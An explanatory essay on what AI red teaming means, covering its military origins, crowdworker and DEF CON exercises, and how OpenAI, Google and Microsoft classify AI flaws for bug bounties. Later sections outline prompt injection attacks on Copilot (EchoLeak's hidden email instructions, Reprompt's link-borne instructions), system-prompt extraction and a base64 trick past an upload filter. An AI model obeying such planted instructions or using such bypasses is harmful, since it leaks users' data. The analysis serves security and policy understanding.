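The colours come from military exercises, but accounts of their origin differ. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) begins with Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces represented Prussian forces and red pieces the enemy. Gillespie and colleagues credit the Cold War American military, which used red for the Soviet Union. The colours may be older than the name, since Feffer and colleagues report that the American military was formally using "red team" by the 1960s.

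Military red teams did not always simulate attacks. After the attacks of September 2001 and intelligence failures in Iraq, a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge their colleagues' assumptions and consider other points of view. Such a red team could do its job by arguing against a plan. The broad use of the term therefore has a precedent older than AI red teaming.

Computer security adopted the narrower meaning. Majumdar and colleagues write that in the 1980s the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators imitate attackers to find weaknesses in classified systems. In the 1990s similar groups were often called "tiger teams". NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, now includes red-team exercises that "simulate attempts by adversaries to compromise organizational information systems". NIST's glossary entry for AI red teaming, however, does not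 mention an adversary.

Two papers from 2022 applied the term "red teaming" to language models. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez and colleagues had one model write test questions for another. The tested chatbot insulted groups of people, leaked private training data and gave out real hospital phone numbers as its own. The other paper, from the AI developer Anthropic, used human testers.

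Few AI specialists without a military or security background had heard of red teaming when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, according to Majumdar and colleagues. By July 2023, AI companies had committed to it at the White House, as Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* recounts. When Biden signed his executive order on AI that October, Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety* (2023) reported that the term had expanded to include any programme that lets users find out which prompts produce bad output.

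### Six exercises under one name

Feffer and colleagues investigated what people did when they said they were red teaming. They examined six publicly documented exercises, surveyed research papers, and read the comments that organisations and individuals had sent to NIST about the order. The table summarises the six exercises.

| System | Organiser | Testers | Rounds of testing | Harmful outputs published |
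|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | Anthropic | Crowdworkers | One | Full set of attacks |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | Experts, for national security risks | One | None |
| Gopher | DeepMind | Language models | One | Examples |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Experts | Several | Examples |
| Bing Chat | Microsoft | Experts | Several | None |
| Several companies' models | The DEF CON conference | Attendees | One | None |

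Most of the exercises had a broad goal, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. The organisers hoped this would lead testers to explore many kinds of problem, but testers with little time tended to repeat whatever worked easily. Crowdworkers and conference attendees spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the developers described red teaming that lasted six or seven months before release. Some of Microsoft's early work on Bing Chat was closer to open-ended experiments to learn what the model could do.

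Testers also had different levels of access to the model. Crowds could only send prompts to a finished model, but some experts also got a version without its guardrails. Using one model to attack another usually required full access to the model's weights. Finding no problems would therefore be weaker evidence if the testers were a crowd with half an hour than if they were experts with six months and an unguarded model, although a company could call both exercises red teaming.

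All six exercises found harmful behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues suggest that conflicts of interest may keep internal teams from ever recommending this, while outsiders usually lack the power to stop a release. Six cases cannot show how often these obstacles explain a release, since a developer might also release a model because it has fixed the problems. But the developers said so little about their fixes that outsiders often could not tell whether the problems had been fixed.

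### The research papers and the comments to NIST

Feffer and colleagues surveyed 104 papers and sorted the risks into "dissentive" ones, where people disagree about what is harmful, and "consentive" ones, where they agree. They classed hate speech and bomb instructions as dissentive, because some people would accept them in some contexts, and leaks of private information as consentive. Of the papers, 69 studied only dissentive risks, 19 only consentive risks, 14 both and two neither.

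They conclude that researchers spend too much effort on output that may be acceptable. Their classification is open to dispute. They treat phishing messages and vulnerable code as unacceptable in any situation, but a security teacher might want a model to write both as examples for students.

The papers also used different methods. People wrote or collected the attacks by hand in 20 papers and had help from AI in 42. Another 14 used a program that keeps altering a prompt until the model fails, and 28 attacked a particular weak point, such as the training process or a language that the model handles badly. Some researchers assumed an attacker who could only type prompts, and others one who could tamper with the training data.

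Feffer and colleagues write that researchers described all these approaches as red teaming. The survey is weaker evidence for this than the six exercises, because its search terms included "jailbreak" as well as "red-teaming", so some of the variety may come from combining two bodies of research.

In its comments to NIST, Google wrote that people often used "red-teaming" as a "catch-all", which it considered confusing and potentially counterproductive. Other companies and civil society groups also asked NIST for a clearer definition, and many offered their own. OpenAI and Mozilla were among those who wanted to distinguish tests of a model from tests of a whole product. OpenAI said it would red team ChatGPT again after changing the interface, even if the model stayed the same.

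Companies and civil society groups disagreed about outside testers. Google wanted NIST to require or recommend them only "where necessary and technologically feasible", but Feffer and colleagues note that Google did not explain how to judge feasibility. Civil society groups wanted outsiders involved throughout development. Google also argued that companies need not publish many of the flaws they find unless users have to act or have been affected by malicious use of a flaw. Publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers, but keeping it secret also spares companies embarrassment.

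Feffer and colleagues conclude that "red teaming" is useful as a broad label for ways to find and reduce harm. They argue that presenting it as an answer to every safety concern about a model verges on "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them much. They propose questions for testers to answer before, during and after the work, so that future exercises are easier to judge. They say a report should at least state what resources the exercise used, whether it met its goals, what the developer fixed and what other tests the system had undergone.

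They criticise red teaming as companies publicly describe it, and accept that companies may do it well in private. The evidence therefore shows that outsiders often cannot judge an exercise, not that the exercises fail. In all six cases, red teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the exercise that Feffer and colleagues list under Claude 1. The researchers recruited 324 people in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid the workers there $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. The workers had to make an AI assistant "behave badly" and get it to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things".

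At each turn the assistant gave two answers, and the worker chose the more harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately let the workers decide what "harmful" meant. After each conversation, the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

The exercise produced 38,961 attacks, which Anthropic published. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of them, so the collection mostly reflects what a small group thought to try. Ganguli and colleagues did not know what expertise the workers had.

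The workers attacked models of three sizes, each in four versions:

- **Plain:** a language model with one example conversation to imitate.
- **Prompted:** a model with 14 example conversations that showed helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.
- **Rejection sampling:** a prompted model that wrote 16 answers, from which a second model picked the two it scored as least harmful.
- **Reinforcement learning:** a model that further training had taught to produce answers the second model scored highly.

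The models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew larger, while size made little difference to the others. Models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at every size, but they tended to avoid harm by being evasive. A model that evaded every question would therefore do well on this test, even though it would be useless to customers.

Nearly half the attacks, 17,739, were on the largest prompted model. Anthropic needed these attacks because it trained the second model on the workers' choices between answers, then used that model to make the other versions safer. The workers were therefore producing training data as well as testing the system. In computer security, by contrast, a red team usually reports a route an attacker could take, and somebody else repairs it.

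### DEF CON in August 2023

The White House co-hosted a much larger public event at DEF CON in Las Vegas. The organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, lists models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), White House official Alan Mislove called the event the first public assessment of its kind.

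Contestants had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The tasks included getting a model to reveal a fake credit card number and getting it to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* records 2,244 users, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages. DEF CON had about seven times as many testers as Anthropic but fewer than half as many conversations, with an average of eight per contestant compared with 120 per Anthropic worker.

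Contestants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. The judges accepted 76% of those involving faulty maths, 61% of those involving false geography and 45% of those involving false legal information, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*. These figures do not measure how often the chatbots make such mistakes, because the contestants chose which conversations to submit, and they submitted only about one for every six they held.

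A model can also get a maths problem wrong without an adversary. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, told CyberScoop that they wanted to tackle "the complexity of the interaction of this technology with human beings". The maths task suits that purpose because an ordinary user might believe the wrong answer. A security specialist would have learned little from it about whether an attacker could steal the model.

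### Security specialists' objections

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, made this objection soon after the event. In *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* (2023), it argued that testing with prompts alone leaves out part of what red teaming means in computer security, where the team imitates a real attack. An attacker might steal the model, poison its training data or extract private data through a connected program. Many systems, such as a hospital's X-ray model, also don't take text, so prompts can't be used to test them.

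Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to examine a whole system, from the decision to build it to its retirement. At the beginning, for example, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. They also object to treating red teaming as strictly adversarial, and want lawyers, managers and ethicists to take part in what they call a critical thinking exercise. This is close to how the Army uses the term "red teaming". Testing a whole system and imitating a particular adversary are therefore separate demands.

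DEF CON held a second exercise in August 2024. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 hackers looked for flaws in one model, OLMo, and a panel that included staff from its developer's safety programme judged their reports. The organisers defined a flaw as behaviour that significantly violated the model card, a document that describes how a model should behave. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) explains that participants had to show that an input was statistically likely to cause the bad output, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

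DEF CON's report on that summer, the *Hackers' Almanack*, included a chapter called "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". The report came out in February 2025, shortly before political leaders and AI executives met in Paris, according to Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025). In it, Sven Cattell, who had run both exercises, wrote that for AI models, "red teaming" in practice means "evaluate". Companies run a set of tests, some of them automated, and report the results. He argued that such tests look for known problems, whereas red teaming should look for unknown ones.

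Cattell doubted that the public could red team a model without documentation of what it was supposed to do. He wanted developers to write down the permitted uses and restrictions, then invite outsiders to report violations, as software companies do with bug bounties. The Almanack adds that "a collection of great hacks has not resulted in systems being made secure", and recommends that developers design for security from the start.

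His argument that no team can cover every possible input also applies to people hunting for bounties. But outsiders can keep testing after a product's release and may think of uses that the developer missed. For AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, the organisers later offered bounties to anyone who showed that an evaluation itself was incomplete or contained errors.

### The developers' broader use

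Developers have a reason to use the term more broadly. A chatbot can produce hateful text whether or not the user is trying to provoke it, and the developer wants to find the problem before users do. Ganguli and colleagues therefore define red teaming as probing a model for harmful output and then changing the model to avoid it. A crowdworker with no knowledge of computer security can do this testing.

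*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says that AI red teaming "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation", but infers from current practice that its main goal is coverage, a view of all the harms a system might cause. The wholesaler's red team instead spent two weeks trying to obtain one price list. In that time, a team that wanted coverage might briefly test a hundred kinds of harm. It would be more likely to find the dangerous advice about chlorine, but less likely to find that a sales clerk would release the price list after a phone call.

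Developers do not all use the term the same way. According to CSET, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA published accounts of their red teaming in 2023 that included conventional attacks on computer systems as well as prompts. Google's account covered attempts to steal a model or plant a backdoor. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports that Anthropic has described red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can prepare the way for automated measurement. The order gave red teaming a larger role, since its results were to help the government judge the most powerful models.

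### The testers' work and values

Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research study red teaming as a job and compare it with content moderation, in which social media companies paid people to review violent and sexual posts. The two jobs have very similar lists of harmful content, and companies began both by relying on their own employees' judgement. Early moderators worked by the rule "Feel bad? Take it down", and the platforms often underestimated harm to groups that their engineers did not belong to.

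Testers' working arrangements affect what they find and whether the public hears about it. Employees usually have secure jobs, but they may be unable to refuse an assignment, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from raising concerns publicly. Outside experts can bring knowledge that a company lacks, but Gillespie and colleagues say companies may offer them prestige or free use of a model instead of money. Outsourcing the work to contractors overseas makes the workers harder to trace and protect.

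Gillespie and colleagues also warn that working with disturbing material can harm red teamers psychologically. Ganguli and colleagues found that their crowdworkers enjoyed the task and reported no significant negative emotions. Those workers could choose topics they felt able to handle and stop after five conversations. People who do the work every day may not have those choices. Gillespie and colleagues say their essay does not rest on a particular empirical study, so it is better evidence of what researchers should investigate than of how common these problems are.

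### What practitioners say counts

In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. More than half had been doing this work for less than a year.

Their descriptions depended on where they worked. A contractor who tested other companies' systems said he simulated hackers to find security flaws. An employee of a technology company said he was there to see how systems and users responded, not only to attack or steal information. A risk management expert compared the work to content moderation done in advance. At a large social media platform, each member of one team monitored an assigned set of keywords, and the team's discussions did not go beyond those keywords.

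In security exercises, a "blue team" traditionally defends the system against the red team. Several interviewees did both jobs, simulating attacks and then recommending fixes. This saves time, but it can mean that nobody has a strong interest in showing that a defence has failed. One interviewee's team produced fake news of weather disasters, which its managers at first considered using to promote their product. The managers later angrily ordered the team to stop its attacks, and the interviewee said they wanted the blue team to win.

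The interviewees were also vague about whom they were protecting. One named teenagers, another named people who easily believe false information, and a third named only the customers of the company's shopping platform. A threat model should specify whom to protect before testing starts, because a test designed to protect shoppers may miss harms to teenagers.

The study can't show how common each meaning of "AI red teaming" is, because Ren and colleagues included only people whose work concerned harm to users. They excluded two people who red teamed AI systems in textile factories, where the risk was defective cloth. Even within this group, people meant different things by the term.

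### Definitions and practice by 2026

NIST's shortened definition still covers all these activities. The usual phrase in the European Union is "adversarial testing", which Red Sky Alliance, a security company, connects with calls for more transparency and reporting. That phrase implies that someone acts as an adversary, which NIST's definition does not require, but does not specify which adversary or whether the test should cover a model or a whole product.

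American policy has also moved away from compulsory checks. According to The Record, a 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework for the government and AI developers, and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. Companies that volunteer have more freedom to decide what to call red teaming than companies legally required to report its results.

Everyday use of the term has converged somewhat. At DEF CON in 2024, CSET found that most people in AI used it to mean "prompt-based adversarial testing", while most attendees with a security background still associated it with breaking into networks. CSET warned that the two kinds of test require different expertise and cannot replace each other.

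*Comparison requires valid measurement* observes that automation has since blurred the difference between red teaming and benchmarking, which runs the same fixed test on every model. It also reports continuing disagreement about what red teaming is and when it works. Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a successful attack, which is the subject of *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026).

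The choice of measure can change a result considerably. Suppose a chatbot gives a forbidden answer to each of a set of prompts 5% of the time. A tester who sends every prompt once will report a success rate of about 5%. Another tester sends every prompt ten times and counts a success if any of the ten answers is forbidden. If the answers are independent, the expected rate is:

*1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40*

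Both testers could call their work AI red teaming under NIST's definition. A customer who saw only the two percentages might think they came from different chatbots, one eight times as easy to attack as the other.

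## Which flaws AI companies count as vulnerabilities

When an outsider reports a flaw in an AI product, the company has to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. The decision affects whether the company pays the finder and whether its customers hear about the problem. Many companies run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws that meet its rules. Some vulnerabilities also get a CVE number, which identifies an entry in a public catalogue that security teams consult. If the company doesn't count the flaw as a vulnerability, it may only send the finder a link to a feedback form.

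### "Jailbreak" and "prompt injection"

Company rules often treat jailbreaks and prompt injections differently, but people disagree about what the two terms mean. Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" in September 2022. By March 2024 so many people were using it for jailbreaks that Willison (2024) published a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing".

The post is part of *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a series that explains the attack with a translation program. The developer writes an instruction, "Translate the following from English into French", and the program adds whatever the user types. If the user types an instruction to write a pirate poem in Spanish instead, the model may write the poem. Willison calls this prompt injection because the program joins untrusted text to the developer's trusted text. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack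 in which a stranger's input becomes part of a command to a database. He defines a jailbreak as an attempt to defeat the safety filters built into the model itself, and he doesn't count an attack as prompt injection unless trusted and untrusted text were joined.

The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection matters to Willison because the two attacks carry different risks. He wrote that the most common result of a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot. A jailbroken model might in theory help somebody make napalm, but he had not heard of a real case. The damage from prompt injection depends on what the application can do. An attack on a translation program can only make it write a silly poem, but an attack on an assistant with access to email can make it send a company's sales figures to a stranger.

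Confusing the terms can also lead a customer to buy the wrong defence. Willison describes a vendor that trains a detector on jailbreaks but sells it as protection against prompt injection. The detector might block a user's request for a napalm recipe in a grandmother's voice, but miss an email containing instructions for the assistant to forward the sales figures. Pillar Security, a vendor in this market, complains of companies that advertise "prompt injection protection" on their product pages without specifying which attacks it covers.

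Two widely used catalogues, OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to Pillar Security. The company accepts that this has some logic, since both attacks use carefully written input to change what a model does, and a single category keeps a catalogue simple. Lin and colleagues and Cisco's framework use the terms similarly.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection also overlap in practice. Developers often put safety rules in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's text. A user who overrides those rules has jailbroken the product by prompt injection, as Willison acknowledges. Some techniques also work for both purposes. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper whose 14 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.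 Attacks adjusted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. In the original tests of most of these defences, the reported attack success rates were nearly zero.

Willison has persuaded some people. A writer at Learn Prompting, a site that teaches people to use language models, describes changing their understanding of the terms after a public discussion that included Willison. But Willison suspected it was too late to correct general usage.

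Willison's definition of prompt injection as a class of attacks also has an awkward case, because text can override a developer's instructions without an attacker. In 2024 someone built a chatbot that answered questions from the documentation for Willison's software. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied as a gerbil, because its search had retrieved a passage containing the sample prompt "Pretend to be a witty gerbil" and the model followed it. Willison called this an accidental prompt injection. Lin and colleagues' rule sorts problems by intent, which makes this a safety problem, but the same mechanism would be a security problem if someone had planted the sentence.

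### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI launched its security bounty in April 2023 and had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The rules exclude jailbreaks, including prompts that get a model to "say bad things", explain how to do bad things or write malicious code. They also exclude hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up.

OpenAI explains in the rules that safety issues in models are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Dealing with them often takes substantial research, so the company asks people to report them through a separate form so that its researchers can use the reports to improve the model. A prompt or answer can still qualify for the bounty if it has a verifiable effect on the security of an OpenAI service.

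OpenAI (2025) made a similar distinction that November in its policy on CVE numbers. The policy covers flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's systems, software or data. It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around content policies, even though it calls them "AI model safety vulnerabilities". Without this exclusion, a jailbreak might qualify for a CVE number, since Qi and colleagues class it as a failure of integrity.

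The policy also leaves out many ordinary security flaws. OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers only to flaws in software it distributes, not to flaws on its own servers. A researcher could receive a reward for reporting a serious flaw in a service on those servers that never appears in the CVE catalogue. The lack of a CVE entry is therefore weak evidence that a product is secure. This may also be one reason why prompt injection appeared so rarely in OWASP's incident data, some of which came from vulnerability databases.

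In March 2026 OpenAI opened a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that pose meaningful risks "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability" (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts reports of third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker's text makes a victim's agent leak data or do something harmful. It also accepts reports of agents that take harmful actions for other reasons, if the report shows that the harm is plausible and material. According to SecurityWeek, the programme covers product design flaws that could lead to material harm.

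The programme's name is surprising for prompt injection, which Willison insists is a security issue. He quotes OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, who in October 2025 called it a "frontier, unsolved security problem". OpenAI's staff can move reports between the two bounties, so the name probably matters less to a researcher than whether either programme will accept the report.

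A third-party injection must work at least half the time to qualify. The hidden instruction that fooled the pool wholesaler's assistant in 18 of 20 attempts would pass easily. This threshold makes a report much easier to check. If an attack works half the time, an employee who tries it five times has a good chance of seeing it succeed:

*1 − (1 − 0.5)⁵ ≈ 0.97*

If an attack works once in a hundred attempts, the employee would need about 300 attempts for a similar chance.

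The threshold is a poorer guide to danger. Suppose an injection works only 10% of the time, and an attacker emails it to 50 employees who each have an assistant. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

*1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995*

OpenAI would not have to reward this attack under the rule, although it would almost certainly succeed against the company.

OpenAI's public safety programme still excludes jailbreaks. Its examples include a jailbreak that makes a model use rude language and one that produces information anyone could find with a search engine. But the company has run private bounties for particular kinds of harm. In July 2026 it made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). To win it, a researcher has to defeat a biological safety challenge that OpenAI has defined in advance.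 The company may pay smaller amounts for partial success. Researchers have to apply, and those accepted sign a confidentiality agreement.

### Google and Microsoft

Google's rules depend more on who is harmed. In October 2023 Google published a table of attacks on its AI products. Google accepted reports of prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account, but rejected reports of jailbreaks and hallucinations that users produced in their own sessions.

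Google applied a similar test to other attacks. An adversarial example counted if it reliably fooled a security control in a way that an attacker could exploit, but not if there was no convincing way to use the model's mistake to cause harm. Gilmer and colleagues had asked researchers to apply a similar standard five years earlier. A poisoned model counted only if its output changed a victim's account or data. If poisoning just made a chatbot give worse answers, the finder would get no reward, although most definitions of AI security would include the attack.

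A year later, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gave three reasons for leaving out jailbreaks:

- **Effect:** A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its effect on users is hard to assess.
- **Duplicates:** Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same flaw.
- **Number:** A model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, and preventing all of them may be impossible.

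Duplicate reports would be a problem for any bounty. One researcher might get bomb instructions by asking for a bedtime story, and another by asking for a film script. If both exploit the same weakness, Google should pay only the first researcher, but if every new story counts as a separate flaw, it could pay for thousands. Google received over 140 reports about generative AI in the first year and paid more than $50,000. About one in six led to a product change, a similar rate to the rest of its bounty programme.

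The separate AI bounty that Google launched in October 2025 excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google said it did not believe a bounty was "the right format for addressing content-related issues", and asked people to report these issues inside its products, where a report can include details of the model and conversation.

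The programme pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data, and up to $15,000 for one that extracts sensitive data. Despite the exclusion, a prompt injection would presumably qualify if it had either result, but not if it only made a chatbot speak in a different style.

Microsoft also considers whether a prompt injection affects anyone besides the attacker. Under the bounty rules for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, injections that have no security impact "on users other than the attacker" typically earn nothing. A separate list for the consumer version of Copilot also excludes injections whose results affect only the attacker. The Microsoft 365 Copilot rules add that reports typically earn nothing if they fit a pattern of vulnerability for which the company is already investigating broad mitigations, so Microsoft could refuse to pay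 for a serious weakness because it is widespread.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak met Microsoft's test for a victim. Researchers at the start-up Aim Security spent about three months working out how Microsoft 365 Copilot worked and found the flaw in January 2025. According to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), the attacker sends an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions for Copilot. When Copilot scans the user's mail, it reads and follows the instructions, searches the user's files for sensitive data and exposes that data to the attacker. It then hides where the instructions came from. The victim doesn't have to click anything, and Aim described EchoLeak as the first known attack of this kind on an AI agent.

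Microsoft treated EchoLeak as a vulnerability. The flaw received the number CVE-2025-32711, according to Red Hot Cyber, a security news site. Microsoft told Goldman that it had updated its products, that the flaw had not affected customers and that they did not need to do anything.

Microsoft's repair took five months, which Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss considered very long. He said Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain the new kind of flaw to them. The company tried a fix in April, then discovered related problems in May. Gruss thought the repair did not remove the basic weakness. Agents process trusted and untrusted text together, so he expected a lasting solution to require either models that can distinguish instructions from data or new controls around every agent.

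Later attacks on Copilot support him. In an attack called Reprompt, the victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link whose address contained an instruction. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) explains that Copilot's protection against leaks applied only to the first request. The attacker therefore told Copilot to do everything twice, then sent further instructions from a server. According to Red Hot Cyber, Microsoft received the report in August 2025 and released a fix on 13 January 2026.

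Two more Copilot flaws followed. SearchLeak also used specially written links and could expose emails and authentication codes. Its number is CVE-2026-42824, according to the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). CoSnitch combined malicious links with false entries in Copilot's memory. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Microsoft numbered it CVE-2026-24301, rated it 8.8 out of 10 and fixed it on its own servers. Under OpenAI's policy, a flaw fixed on the company's own servers would generally not receive a number, however severe.

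### John Russell's four reports

In January 2026 Microsoft was also in a dispute with the cybersecurity engineer John Russell, who had reported four problems in Copilot. According to the security company TecnetOne, Russell had used direct and indirect prompt injection to reveal the system prompt, got forbidden files past Copilot's upload filter, and run commands in the isolated Linux computer that Copilot uses for some tasks.

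The filter attracted the most discussion. Russell encoded a forbidden file in base64, a way of writing any file as ordinary characters, and uploaded it as text. He could then rebuild the file inside the session.

Microsoft closed the cases because the reports "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", as quoted by the blog HackingPassion. According to TecnetOne, Microsoft judged the reports by its "bug bar", its published criteria for what counts as an exploitable vulnerability. Microsoft found that the behaviour crossed no defined security boundary, affected only the user's own session, and gave nobody greater privileges or unauthorised access to data.

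Other companies treat similar findings in a consistent way. OpenAI's rules describe running commands inside ChatGPT's isolated computer as an intended feature, and include a way for researchers to check whether they have escaped from it. According to TecnetOne's summary, OWASP doesn't consider revealing a system prompt a vulnerability in itself, because the danger comes from what the prompt contains or protects. A customer who reads the pool wholesaler's system prompt learns a business secret if it includes the largest discount the assistant may offer, but almost nothing if it only contains an instruction to be polite.

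Russell replied that Claude, Anthropic's model, had refused the inputs that Copilot accepted. This is a good answer to people who defended Microsoft by arguing that all language models have such limits, because it suggests that a company can block at least these inputs. But it doesn't answer Microsoft's own argument, because Microsoft's filter may protect nothing that belongs to another user even if another product has a better filter. Claude's refusal of these inputs also doesn't show that it would refuse reworded versions.

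The upload filter is the least clear of Russell's cases. If Microsoft blocks certain files because they could damage its servers, getting one through is a step towards an attack. If it blocks them because Copilot handles them badly, the user has only avoided an inconvenience. Outside researchers can't easily tell which purpose the filter serves, so Microsoft could reduce such disputes by stating which restrictions it regards as security boundaries.

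Another participant in the debate described a Word document whose invisible instructions made Copilot behave erratically and crash. Someone who receives such a document loses the use of the assistant. Because this loss of availability affects someone other than the attacker, the flaw could pass a test that Russell's reports failed.

### Six flaws under three companies' rules

The table applies the companies' rules to six flaws. Google's entries combine its 2023 table with its 2025 programme, and Microsoft's entries combine its bounty rules with its decisions on EchoLeak and Russell's reports.

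| Flaw | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email makes an assistant send out the victim's files | Safety bounty, if it works at least half the time | Bounty for leaking sensitive data | Vulnerability, as with EchoLeak |
| A user gets a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb | Not in either public bounty | Excluded | Typically no bounty, if no other user's security suffers |
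| One jailbreak defeats a whole set of biological safety questions | Private bounty of up to $50,000 | Excluded as a jailbreak | No special treatment in the Copilot rules cited above |
| A chatbot invents a false answer | Excluded | Excluded | Typically no bounty |
| A user reveals the system prompt | Excluded, unless it affects a service's security | Accepted in 2023 if the prompt contained sensitive information | Not a vulnerability in Russell's case |
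| A user runs commands in the product's isolated computer | Intended feature | Depends on whether it meets the general test for a security or abuse issue | Not a vulnerability in Russell's case |

The companies agree most about the first flaw, where an attacker harms another user, and least about the universal biology jailbreak. Google reserves the highest reward in its AI programme for attacks such as changing a victim's account. OpenAI offers two and a half times that amount for the jailbreak.

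### Discrete and fixable

OpenAI's original reason for excluding jailbreaks reflects how security work normally proceeds. Willison, who had two decades of related programming experience, wrote that somebody finds a vulnerability, works out a fix, applies it and tells everyone. A bounty suits that process because the company can see what it has paid for. For example, a misconfigured login page is a discrete bug because an engineer can correct it and check that the attack no longer works.

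But companies do not apply the reason consistently to prompt injection. Willison wrote in 2023 that nobody knew how to fix it, and two years later he still saw no reliable defence. Yet by 2026 OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all accepted at least some reports of attacks that used it. EchoLeak counted as a vulnerability even though the prompt injection it relied on had no complete fix.

One can defend the companies' position by separating the model's weakness from the route an attacker takes through the product. Microsoft couldn't make Copilot's model immune to hidden instructions, but it could close the route EchoLeak used. In Reprompt's case, it could apply its protection to every request instead of only the first. Each route is a fairly separate flaw, even though they all depend on the same unsolved problem. The wholesaler's application security team took the same approach when it restricted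 the assistant's permissions.

In many jailbreaks, a user types a request into a chatbot and the chatbot answers, so the company has no connector to remove or link to block. It can train the model to refuse that wording, but the user can try another. This is a good reason to treat a typical jailbreak differently from EchoLeak.

The lack of a discrete fix is a weaker reason to exclude every jailbreak, because some may have one. Suppose a developer's filter checks only the first 10,000 words of a conversation, and a user gets bomb instructions by asking after that point. The developer can extend the check, so the flaw is as discrete as the one in Reprompt. OpenAI's safety bounty leaves room for such cases, since it may reward a flaw outside its listed categories if there is a direct path to user harm and the fix consists of "actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI still requires a discrete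 fix there but no longer assumes that safety problems can't have one.

The biology bounty shows that a company can pay for jailbreaks even without a discrete fix. OpenAI chooses the questions in advance, so it and the researcher can agree on what counts as success. It also requires a method that defeats the whole challenge, which is harder to find than one that produces a single bad answer, so the company has fewer duplicates to sort out. These choices address two of Google's objections. It is still unclear whether OpenAI can repair every weakness that researchers find, and the confidentiality agreements make this hard for outsiders to check. The company may consider it worth $50,000 to learn that its safeguards have failed, even if it can't fully repair them.

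Google's objection about the user's own session is also less convincing for biology. A person who uses a model to make a dangerous virus harms people who may never have used the model. Rules that require harm to another user come from computer security, where the victim usually owns the account or the data. AI safety also covers harm to members of the public who may have no account or data involved. The objection is reasonable for rude language, which only the person who asked for it has to read.

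### Proposals for wider reporting

Researchers have asked companies to pay for more kinds of flaw, and Google acknowledged in its review of the first year that academics and bug hunters had told it to "do more". It planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks and other excluded flaws, partly to learn how to measure their effects and recognise duplicates. A grant pays for the study whether or not it produces a new attack, so Google would not have to decide in advance which jailbreaks are duplicates.

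*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues for paying people who disclose safety vulnerabilities. Many people already look for these vulnerabilities for entertainment and post them on Twitter. A reward would encourage them to tell the developer, who could use the reports to improve later models or, if a risk was grave enough, to decide whether to suspend a model. The same argument applies to ordinary users, who may discover a problem by accident during realistic use. Feedback forms already collect some of these reports for free, so the case for paying depends on whether it produces better reports or gets them to the developer before the public sees them.

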